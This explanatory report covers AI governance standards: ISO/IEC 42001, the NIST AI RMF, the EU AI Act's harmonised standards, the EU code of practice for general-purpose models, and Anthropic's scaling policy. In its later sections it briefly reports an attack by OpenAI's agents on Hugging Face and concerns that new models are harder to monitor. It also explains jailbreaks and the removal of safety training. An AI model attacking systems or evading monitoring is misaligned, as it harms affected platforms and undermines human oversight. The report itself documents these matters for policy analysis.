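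Like people, the models had trouble with options. Where the specification offered a choice instead of a single requirement, agreement fell from 89% to 52%, although this result concerns only one rule. The models also agreed less when given only part of the specification than when given none of it. In another case, they followed a faulty example in the specification and wrote ten invalid declarations, whereas they had written none without the specification.

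The specification's structure did make it easier to use, because each document stated which others it depended on. A program could therefore select only the documents relevant to a task, which cut the text by about 71% on average. Drafters of long standards could help coding agents in the same way, and human readers would benefit too.

The experiment tested particular models on one kind of conversion, using a specification written for the study. Newer models may follow rules more reliably. The researchers spent about $74 on model use for the entire project, which shows how cheap code has become to produce, but this excludes their time writing the specification and checking the results.

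Coding agents probably save more work in programming than in interpreting a standard or testing the result. For example, an agent might have shortened the programming of exported templates in C++, but the long design work before it would have been harder to hand over. The code also still needs security reviews and maintenance, and someone has to take responsibility for it even though no person wrote it.

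Reducing the work of programming can still change an implementer's decision. If agents halved the work of adding repeating events in the earlier calendar example, the share of supporting apps needed to justify them would fall from 30% to 15%. A company would still leave the feature out if only 10% of apps supported it. Authors who ignore Agent Plugins would also keep ignoring it, since adopting it already takes almost no programming. For sampling, an agent could write the approval screen in an afternoon, but users would still have to read and judge every request.

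## AI management standards: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

A company that skips a mandatory feature of a protocol often finds out quickly, because its software stops working with other companies' software. Management standards for AI have no such check. They call for written policies, assigned responsibilities and records, and an organisation can neglect any of these without making its software incompatible with anyone else's.

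The two best-known examples are ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023. Both are voluntary. An organisation can obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 but not for the AI RMF. Both let each organisation decide much of what applies to it, so two companies can follow the same document and do quite different things.

### Clauses, controls and exclusions

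A company that assesses loan applications for several banks might buy an AI system that recommends approving or refusing each one, and have its staff review the refusals. ISO/IEC 42001 has seven clauses of requirements for such a company, numbered 4 to 10. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that these clauses follow the same structure as ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security.

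Clauses 4 to 10 are all mandatory. The company first decides which activities the management system covers (clause 4). Its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (5), and the company assesses the risks, including the effects on applicants (6). It trains staff and keeps documents (7), carries out its plans (8), audits itself (9) and corrects the problems it finds (10).

Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups, on subjects such as data, suppliers and information for users. The company compares its own safeguards with this list and records the result in a *statement of applicability*, which gives a reason for including or excluding each control. Part of the loan company's statement might look like this:

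| Subject of the control | Applies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals | Yes | A wrong refusal can cost someone a home |
| Logs of the system's operation | Yes | Staff need them to investigate complaints |
| Preparation of training data | No | The supplier trains the system |
| Division of responsibilities with suppliers | Yes | The company depends on the supplier for corrections |

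The standard thus officially allows subsetting. If a company could include or omit each of the 38 controls independently, there would be about 275 billion possible statements. This variety does less harm than OSI's six combinations of transport and network service, because two companies' management systems never have to exchange a message. But it makes certificates harder to compare, since a bank choosing between two certified suppliers would have to read both statements. An exclusion can also become wrong. If the loan company starts retraining the system on its own applications, somebody has to notice that the third row no longer holds.

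An outside body certifies a company to ISO/IEC 42001, usually for three years, and returns each year for a smaller *surveillance audit*. The auditor examines how the company manages AI. The standard does not, for example, limit the share of creditworthy applicants that a lending system may turn down. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the standard is not a technical specification for individual AI systems, so a certificate does not automatically mean that the company complies with the EU AI Act. European standards bodies have written a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286, for complying with the Act.

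### NIST's functions and suggested actions

The AI RMF divides the work into four functions, with 19 categories and 72 subcategories:

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Govern | Sets policies and responsibilities | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for and whom it could harm | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
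| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |

Each subcategory describes an outcome and leaves the method open. Under MAP 1.5, for example, an organisation determines and documents how much risk it will tolerate. The loan company could meet this by documenting that it accepts wrong refusals in either 2% or 20% of cases.

In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, down from more than 400 in the draft. If a company spent two working days on each of 200 actions, the work would still take one person 400 working days, or nearly two years.

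NIST calls this document a profile, but it adds suggestions from which each organisation chooses, whereas GOSIP fixed the options for federal purchases of OSI products. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) is closer to a profile in GOSIP's sense. It adapts the framework for developers of general-purpose models and marks some subcategories as high priority, including the one on risk tolerance.

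### Who uses them

*LAAF* (2026), which proposes a way to assign accountability for AI applications, calls the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 "thin" because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. BSI (2026), a British standards body that also sells certification, wrote in April that few organisations had a certificate.

Surveys give much higher figures, but for weaker measures such as influence on decisions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 36% of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001 had influenced their decisions about responsible AI, compared with 33% for the NIST framework and 60% for the EU's data protection law. The survey, conducted with the consultancy McKinsey, excluded China. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey, gives a sample of about 500 organisations and describes the respondents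 as having direct responsibility for AI governance or investment, or expertise in it. Such people are more likely than their colleagues to have heard of a management standard. BSI reports a survey in which 26% said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, but those steps could range from a first meeting to a full audit.

Several large AI companies have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that its AI management system was certified, including its policies for designing, developing and deploying AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also records the standard. Microsoft's certificate covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, according to Bell's *Microsoft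 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2025).

It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In June 2026 StackPosture, a website that compiles such information, marked OpenAI's certificate as verified. In July OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) listed three audit programmes for its enterprise products, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

A certificate's scope matters as much as its existence. Microsoft's certificate covers two products and does not show how Microsoft or its suppliers train the models behind them. A frontier developer could in principle get a certificate for how it manages an office chatbot and leave its most capable unreleased model outside the certified management system.

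The certifiers also need oversight, because the companies they audit pay them. National accreditation bodies provide it. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report on workshops about standards in other industries, recommended studying how to designate accreditation bodies for AI, so that certifiers would judge companies consistently. ISO/IEC (2025) has since published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. AWS got its first certificate before these requirements came out.

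### Certificates without the practice

Researchers who study management standards call it *decoupling* when an organisation holds a certificate but does not follow the standard in its daily work. For example, a loan company's policy may require a person to review every refusal. If one employee has to review 300 a day, she may approve the refusals without reading them. The records will still contain 300 signed reviews, so an auditor who checks only whether the reviews took place will not detect the problem.

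A company can profit from signing off on reviews without doing them carefully. Suppose the certificate wins the loan company a contract worth 100,000 euros, paperwork and audits cost 30,000, and careful reviews cost another 50,000. The company earns 20,000 euros if it reviews carefully and 70,000 if it only collects signatures, unless the bank finds out and cancels the contract. Careful reviews are more profitable on average only if the chance of discovery exceeds 50%.

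Suppose a longer standard raises the cost of real practice from 50,000 to 80,000 euros. Careful reviews would then lose the company 10,000 euros whatever the bank does. It will rely on signatures if the chance of discovery is below 70%, and go without the certificate if it is higher. Complexity therefore affects a management standard differently from a protocol. Where checks are weak, more requirements may reduce the number of organisations that do the work without changing the number of certificates.

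Christmann and Taylor (2006) found a similar pattern in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*. They surveyed companies in China certified to ISO 9000, the family of quality-management standards that includes ISO 9001, about how closely they followed the standard in practice. Companies complied more closely when their customers cared about the standard, monitored them and were likely to punish failures. Because the companies reported their own behaviour, the survey probably understates the gap between certification and practice, but the differences between companies suggest that certificates do not all indicate the same level of compliance.

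The evidence for AI is so far only indirect. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had the language model GPT-5.5 play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to the person in charge of the system. In each role, it applied the NIST framework to three difficult cases, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. The lender used either a conventional model that scores applicants or an assistant based on a language model. GPT-5.5 gave five answers for each combination of role, case and system, and a language model scored the 120 answers.

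The simulated employees had little trouble turning the framework into tasks for their own roles, but more trouble getting warnings to someone with the authority to act on them and getting that person's decisions back to the people who had to carry them out. The framework also suited the scoring model better than it suited the assistant, because much of the assistant's risk comes from how much loan officers rely on it.

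The study included no real employees, and Simons and Broniatowski say they did not set out to predict how real employees would behave. Language models don't face workplace pressures such as deadlines or fear of a manager. The study is useful mainly for identifying where a framework might fail in a real company. Repeating the exercise with actual lenders would be a sensible next step.

### Standards that practitioners do not know

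A survey from software development suggests that many people do not know what the relevant standard says, although the concept of decoupling presupposes that they do. The survey covered *requirements engineering*, which is the work of finding out and writing down what a system should do. The field's core standard is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. *A Study about the Knowledge and Use of Requirements Engineering Standards* (Franch, Glinz and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 90 practitioners, collected over six weeks in early 2019.

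About 47% of those who had worked as requirements engineers or business analysts did not know the core standard. Among all respondents, 27.8% knew neither the core standard nor its predecessor, IEEE 830-1998. Seven of the original 90 respondents said they used the core standard in every project, which is 14.3% of the 49 who knew it and said how often they used it.

The true level of knowledge was probably lower still. Franch and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and about half held a professional certificate in requirements engineering. People with no interest in the subject had little reason to answer. The sample is also small, and the data are seven years old.

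Few respondents said complexity kept them from using standards effectively. Of the 44 who named an obstacle, one called standards too complicated and three found them difficult to read, while nine mentioned insufficient knowledge or skills and eight said their company gave requirements work too little attention. However, people who have never opened a standard can't report that it is too complex. Some companies still used the standard that ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 had officially replaced, and Franch and colleagues suggest that it may survive partly because it is much shorter and more concise.

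Most respondents who used a standard had chosen it themselves. On average, personal choice made up 51.1% of the reasons they gave, and pressure from employers, customers or regulators made up 33.5%. ISO/IEC 42001 differs because the company seeks the certificate, often to satisfy customers. That should make the standard better known among managers, though not necessarily among the engineers who build the systems. In the survey that Stanford HAI reports, 59% of organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, and 48% named budgets.

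### The case for certification and tailoring

Certification can also lead to real change. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and wages, which would be surprising if certification changed only a company's paperwork.

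Part of the gap may exist because well-managed companies that expect to grow have more reason to seek a certificate, and matching on past data cannot fully correct for this. The benefits were also uneven. Levine and Toffel found no evidence that the total cost of workplace injuries fell. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so this doesn't mean the standard failed, but it is a reason not to treat commercial success as evidence of less harm.

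Organisations that already have management systems can adopt ISO/IEC 42001 with less work. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, introduced the standard alongside an AI assistant for its staff. The company first compared the standard's requirements with its existing systems for information security, quality and other areas, and reused what overlapped. It then monitored the assistant's use and regularly interviewed staff about how well it worked. This is one company's account of its own project, and other companies may have done much less.

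Defenders of the NIST framework can add that users are meant to choose among its suggestions. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays and a shop that uses it to write product descriptions face different risks, and requiring both to follow all 72 suggestions would waste the shop's time. The levels in aviation software also match duties to risk, but a regulator can overrule the manufacturer's assessment. A company that uses the NIST framework usually assesses its own risks and decides which suggestions to ignore.

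### How to tell real adoption from symbolic adoption

Luis Aranda, an OECD economist, told a 2026 conference that standards describe what good looks like but not "how to measure good" (White, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*). The available surveys illustrate this difficulty with measurement. In the one reported by Stanford HAI, 25% of organisations said their responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. Yet the share that had experienced an incident stayed at 8%, and among those that had, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

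These answers don't prove that the policies failed. In a sample of about 500, 8% is only about 40 organisations, and companies with better procedures may notice incidents they used to miss. The share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy also fell from 24% to 11%, but counts of policies and reported incidents can't establish whether the policies work.

Direct tests would provide better evidence. An auditor could add 100 plainly wrong refusals to the loan company's review queue without warning the staff. If the reviewers caught 90, the company would clearly be doing the reviews, but if they caught five, the signatures would be weak evidence of real review. At a frontier developer, an auditor could report a fictitious danger in a model through the normal channels and see whether the report reached anyone who could stop a release.

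Records of decisions, particularly costly ones, would help too. A company whose risk process has delayed a product or withdrawn a model has probably done more than fill in forms. If the process has approved every proposal for three years, that might reflect excellent engineering or an uncritical committee. An outsider would need to read some of the drafts that were rejected or amended before approval to know which.

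Researchers could test whether certification itself makes a difference by following companies for several years before and after they obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification and comparing them with similar companies that apply later. They would need to measure outcomes that the companies don't report themselves, such as upheld complaints or the results of independent tests on their systems. Certifiers could help by publishing the scope of each certificate, the excluded controls and how often they refuse or suspend certification. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings, a result that would be more informative if the public knew how many other companies had failed theirs.

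## The European standards for high-risk AI systems

The European Union has ordered its own set of standards, separate from ISO/IEC 42001, to help companies comply with the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI. The standards are voluntary, but companies that use them gain a legal advantage.

The standards concern *high-risk* AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal guide, describes two kinds. The first is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside check before sale, such as a lift or a medical device. The second is a system that serves a listed purpose, such as scoring loan applicants, in one of eight areas, which include education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

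### How the law uses standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have set broad requirements and left standards bodies to write the technical detail. For the AI Act, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests the standards and sends observers to the meetings, but its staff do not draft the text.

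When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if it passes, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A *provider*, meaning a company that develops an AI system or sells one under its own name, then gains a *presumption of conformity* by following the standard. Authorities must assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's FAQ, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

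Suppose a regulator doubts that a loan-scoring system keeps adequate records of its recommendations. If the supplier followed a cited standard on logging, the regulator would have to show that the records still fall short of the law; otherwise, the supplier would have to show that they comply.

Providers may take the second route, but their technical documentation must then describe in detail how they met the Act's requirements. They can use other standards to meet them. But under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of some biometric systems, such as face recognition, may check their own conformity only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, an outside body must check it.

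The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. In its revised request of 2025, the European Commission describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which run from risk management to cybersecurity. A provider that follows only part of a standard gets the presumption for the requirements that part covers.

These standards do not yet help developers of general-purpose models meet their own duties under the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Commission has not requested standards for such models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them the presumption of conformity.

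### The set of standards

The Commission asked for standards on ten topics. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists the committee's main documents. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The documents correspond roughly to the topics as follows.

| Topic | Main documents |
|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias |
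| Logging | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision |
| Robustness | No separate document on the list |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 |

JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was developing another 35. Few providers will need all 53, because the total includes background reports and standards on subjects outside the request, such as the skills of professional AI ethicists. The ten documents in the table better reflect what the Act calls for, and only the one on quality management was finished.

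Some of these documents depend on others through *normative references*, which make the content of one standard part of another's requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* draft (May 2026) contains a normative reference to prEN 18229-1, so a provider cannot be sure of conforming to the risk standard until both documents are final. In May, the title of prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July these topics were in three separate parts, so the drafters may have to decide which parts the reference should include.

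The quality-management standard is less closely tied to the others. Its October 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), had no normative references and explained in an annex how it relates to them, so a company can start with it alone. But the draft referred readers to Annex F of the risk standard for more about fundamental rights, and the May draft of that standard has no Annex F and covers those rights in Annex C. The published edition may well have corrected this small error, which is hard to avoid when related documents are all changing at once.

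### From one article to 70 pages

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to manage risks throughout the life of a high-risk system. They have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, test the system and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The draft standard expands this article into 32 pages of requirements, plus about 15 pages of definitions and 17 pages of annexes.

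For the supplier of a loan-scoring system, the process might look like this:

1. The supplier describes the intended purpose, which is to recommend approval or refusal. It also describes foreseeable misuse, such as staff who accept every refusal without reading it.
2. It looks for hazards and traces each one to a possible harm. If the training data contain few self-employed people, the system may misjudge them, and a family may lose a home it could have afforded.
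3. It estimates how probable and how severe this harm is.
4. It compares the estimate with its own criteria for acceptable risk.
5. It reduces the risk, perhaps by collecting more data, and tests whether the change worked.
6. It judges the risk that remains, for each hazard and overall, and keeps collecting information after lenders start using the system.

The supplier stores the resulting records in a *risk management file*. The drafters took the definition of this term from ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, so device manufacturers will find parts of the document familiar, though a software start-up probably will not.

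The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable level. Suppose the supplier tests its system on 2,000 creditworthy employees and 2,000 creditworthy self-employed people. The system wrongly refuses 60 of the employees (3%) and 120 of the self-employed (6%). It fails if the supplier's criteria allow a gap of one percentage point between groups, but passes if they allow five. The supplier can't just choose a convenient number, because it has to take accepted good practice into account, and an annex deals with the evidence for such criteria. Two careful companies could still reach different answers.

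The Commission's Joint Research Centre acknowledged in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief written soon after the Act's adoption, that a general standard cannot prescribe the right measures for every system. It wanted clear requirements on the process, the results and the criteria that providers must consider.

Standards can be more precise about logging. The brief suggested a minimum set of entries for all systems, such as the time, the software version, the user's actions and decisions, and information about the model. A programmer can implement such a list and an automatic test can check the result, but no automatic test can establish whether a five-point gap between groups of loan applicants is acceptable.

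Most providers in the AI Act's eight listed areas will assess their own systems before sale, whereas a regulator can reject an aircraft manufacturer's hazard assessments.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's publication, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Commission revised the request in June 2025. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), JTC 21's presentation to EU governments, gives the new deadline as August 2026. The Parliament's note gives August 2025, which is probably a mistake because it is only two months after the revised request.

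In the presentation, the committee attributed the delay to the technical complexity of standards that were the first of their kind, the time needed for consensus, and an influx of experts new to drafting. The Joint Research Centre had noticed earlier that members struggled to agree on which documents to write and what each should cover. Procedure and disagreement also delayed OSI's committees for years, but OSI had a rival that already worked. JTC 21 has no such rival, since no other set of standards can give the presumption of conformity.

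In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee's working groups would then comment on the drafts before a public consultation. If the consultation went well, the drafts could skip the usual final vote.

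Where that vote is skipped, the committee will deal with comments from the consultation in the next edition. A provider that points out an ambiguity could therefore see it appear unchanged in the published standard, and have to build its compliance system around it and then revise the system when the second edition comes out. FHIR's connectathons were a way to catch such problems earlier.

The late standards eventually delayed the law. The rules for systems in the eight listed areas were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In May, The Brussels Times reported a provisional deal to move that date to 2 December 2027, and to apply the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The preamble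 to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

### The first citation

In EU law, a "harmonised standard" is a European standard that a standards body has adopted at the Commission's request for use with EU legislation. Drafts don't meet this definition, though people often call them harmonised standards. The definition doesn't require publication in the Official Journal, but the presumption of conformity does, so a standard can be harmonised for months without giving that presumption.

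EN 18286, the quality-management standard, has now passed both stages. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Official Journal published a Commission decision citing it. The Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reports in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The Parliament's note, updated on 21 October, lists no other cited standard and describes the rest as still under development.

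EN 18286 covers the quality system that the Act requires providers to have. The October 2025 draft treats quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, and has sections on design, data, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A company can add these to its existing quality system, and annexes match the clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission ordered a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not fit the quality system required by the Act.

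The citation gives providers limited help. The Commission's request mentions Articles 9 to 15 of the Act when it explains the presumption of conformity, but the quality management requirements are in Article 17. Providers should therefore check what legal benefit the citation gives them. A well-organised supplier also still has to show that its loan system keeps adequate records and makes sufficiently accurate recommendations, and the standards for those requirements are not finished.

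### What providers expect to pay

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European AI providers, including the defence company Helsing and the model developer Mistral, about the draft standards. The study came from the German AI Association, a trade group, and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI website, summarises the results.

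The study estimated that complying through the standards would cost small and medium-sized companies at least about €200,000 a year, and large companies much more. That amount is 10% of revenue for a supplier with annual sales of €2 million, and 0.4% for one with sales of €50 million. Implementing a single standard could take six to twelve months, and the study counted about 35 documents, some of which are relevant only because others refer to them.

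Small companies have to buy these documents and find people who can interpret them. They also have less influence over the text, because large companies, many of them from outside Europe, dominate the committees. The article warns that the resulting standards may suit established businesses and be impractical for others. It recommends fewer standards, well-funded subsidies for small companies, broader participation and a delay of at least 12 months.

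The EU has since granted the delay, giving systems in the eight listed areas 16 more months and AI in regulated products 12. The committee's list has not become noticeably shorter.

The cost figures are forecasts, since no standard was final when the interviews took place. They also come from companies that would benefit from lighter rules, and the study is from organisations that represent or invest in such companies. The count of 35 documents probably also overstates the work, because a supplier of loan software does not need a standard for computer vision, and companies can reuse much of the work on one standard for another.

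A larger problem is that the estimates combine the cost of the standards with the cost of the law. The law would require the loan supplier to manage risks and keep logs even without JTC 21's standards. To isolate the cost of the standards, researchers would have to compare providers that follow them with similar providers that comply by other means, which won't be possible until the rules apply. The interviews are more useful for identifying difficulties, such as the shortage of skilled staff, than for estimating costs.

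### The case for detail

Vague legal requirements can also be expensive to meet. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. A supplier with ten employees would have to work out what this means for loan decisions, perhaps with a lawyer and a statistician, and a regulator might still disagree. If 300 small suppliers each spent €20,000 on that question, they would spend €6 million in total. A good standard could answer much of the question for all of them.

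The Commission makes this argument when it says that cited standards offer legal certainty and reduce the risk of legal challenges. The Digital Omnibus also supports it, since it concluded that missing standards had made compliance harder. On this view, the companies in the interview study would face higher costs without the standards, particularly if they were small.

How much guesswork a longer standard removes depends on what the added detail covers. With a list of required log entries, a small company knows what to build, but if the standard gives it a procedure for setting its own criteria for acceptable risk, the company must still make the hardest decision itself, after paying for the document. The Joint Research Centre wanted standards to be prescriptive but warned that too many requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if they were abstract or open-ended.

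Drafters can limit the burden on small companies in other ways. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 allows a provider's size to affect how it implements the requirements, as long as the level of protection stays the same. The Digital Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies. Neither measure shortens the text a company has to read to find out what applies to it.

### Who writes the standards

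Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, shares the concern about large companies raised in the interview study. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts work for, which clients the consultants represent, and what the committees discuss in their meetings.

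The group based its argument partly on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment about building materials in which the EU's highest court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. It argued that if standards have legal force, their drafting should meet the same openness requirements as other EU rules.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely and check each standard before citing it. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. If the European Parliament or a member state objects after a standard is cited, the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation. But the Commission regards drafting as a private activity that the standards bodies control.

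The Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC say the committee has attracted the widest participation of any European work on AI standards, and they have set up a task group to make the committee more inclusive. Without a public list of affiliations, outsiders cannot verify the claim about participation or the complaint about large companies.

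The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thanked the Commission for its detailed response of 12 February 2026 in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent. Her requests are not legally binding. More openness could help implementers as well as campaigners, because a small provider that can read the minutes may learn why the committee chose an awkward requirement and what it was meant to achieve. It might also slow the committee down, if members became less willing to compromise in public.

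### Early signs

It is too early to judge these standards by their use. When the Ombudsman made her request, EN 18286 had been applicable for about six weeks, and the high-risk rules would not apply for another year. Companies may be preparing, but no regulator has yet had to decide whether a company that followed the standards also complied with the rules.

The dates of the next citations will be an early sign. If a standard takes six to twelve months to implement, the Commission would have to cite the remaining ones by about the start of December 2026 to give providers in the eight listed areas a full year. Any standard it cites after early June 2027 would leave them less than six months. Some companies would then probably develop their own solutions and have little reason to switch later. The EU could also postpone the rules again, which would reward companies that had waited.

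If some clauses of a standard fall short of the Act, the Commission can cite the standard with restrictions that exclude those clauses. Providers would then have to work out for themselves how to meet the requirements the excluded clauses were meant to cover. Frequent restrictions would suggest that the accelerated drafting had saved less time than it appeared to.

Once the rules apply, researchers could ask providers which standards they followed in full, which they followed in part, and which they replaced with their own methods. The answers would be most useful broken down by company size. If small providers mostly avoid the standards while large ones use them, the concerns raised in the interview study will look justified. If small providers use them more, the argument about legal certainty will gain support, although some small providers may use the standards only because customers insist.

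Regulators can request the risk management files, which will give them better evidence than a survey can. They could compare the limits that several suppliers of loan software have set for wrongful refusals. If one supplier allows a gap of one percentage point between groups and another allows ten, the standard will have provided a procedure for suppliers but not a common level of protection for loan applicants.

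## Safety commitments of frontier AI developers

The European standards for high-risk systems have little effect on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies follow other detailed rules, in a European code of practice that most of them have signed and in safety policies they write themselves. A company that writes its own policy also implements it, judges whether it has complied and can change the rules. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. The revisions are an unusually clear record of which detailed requirements a developer kept and which it gave up.

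### The European code of practice

The Commission published the code in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. It has short chapters on transparency and copyright, and a chapter of about 40 pages on safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and contains ten commitments, each divided into more specific measures.

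Under the safety chapter, a developer that wants to release a new model in Europe writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks. It then identifies the risks of that particular model, including four that the code lists: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. It tests the model, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and protects the model against misuse and theft. Before the release, it reports on this work to the Commission's AI Office. The other commitments cover internal responsibilities, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents.

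The developer defines its own levels of acceptable risk, as providers do under the draft European risk standard.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. The safety chapter is the longest of the three, so length cannot have been xAI's main concern. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

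The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

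Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell want the Commission to go further. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, they call for the full range of enforcement, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. The FAA similarly relied on what Boeing told it about the 737 MAX, although it could at least withhold approval.

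### How Anthropic's policy worked until 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. The policy called the triggers *capability thresholds* and grouped the safeguards into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs).

One threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use weapons of mass destruction. Such models required ASL-3, which covered deployment and security. The deployment part dealt with *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. The security part protected the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

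Anthropic's policy required it to test a new model thoroughly if the model was notably more capable than the last one tested this way. The policy defined this as a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements after initial training. The testers had to use versions without the usual safety training, since an attacker might remove it. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

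If the safeguards were not ready, the policy allowed Anthropic to use a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If that was impossible, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

A footnote weakened all these commitments. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

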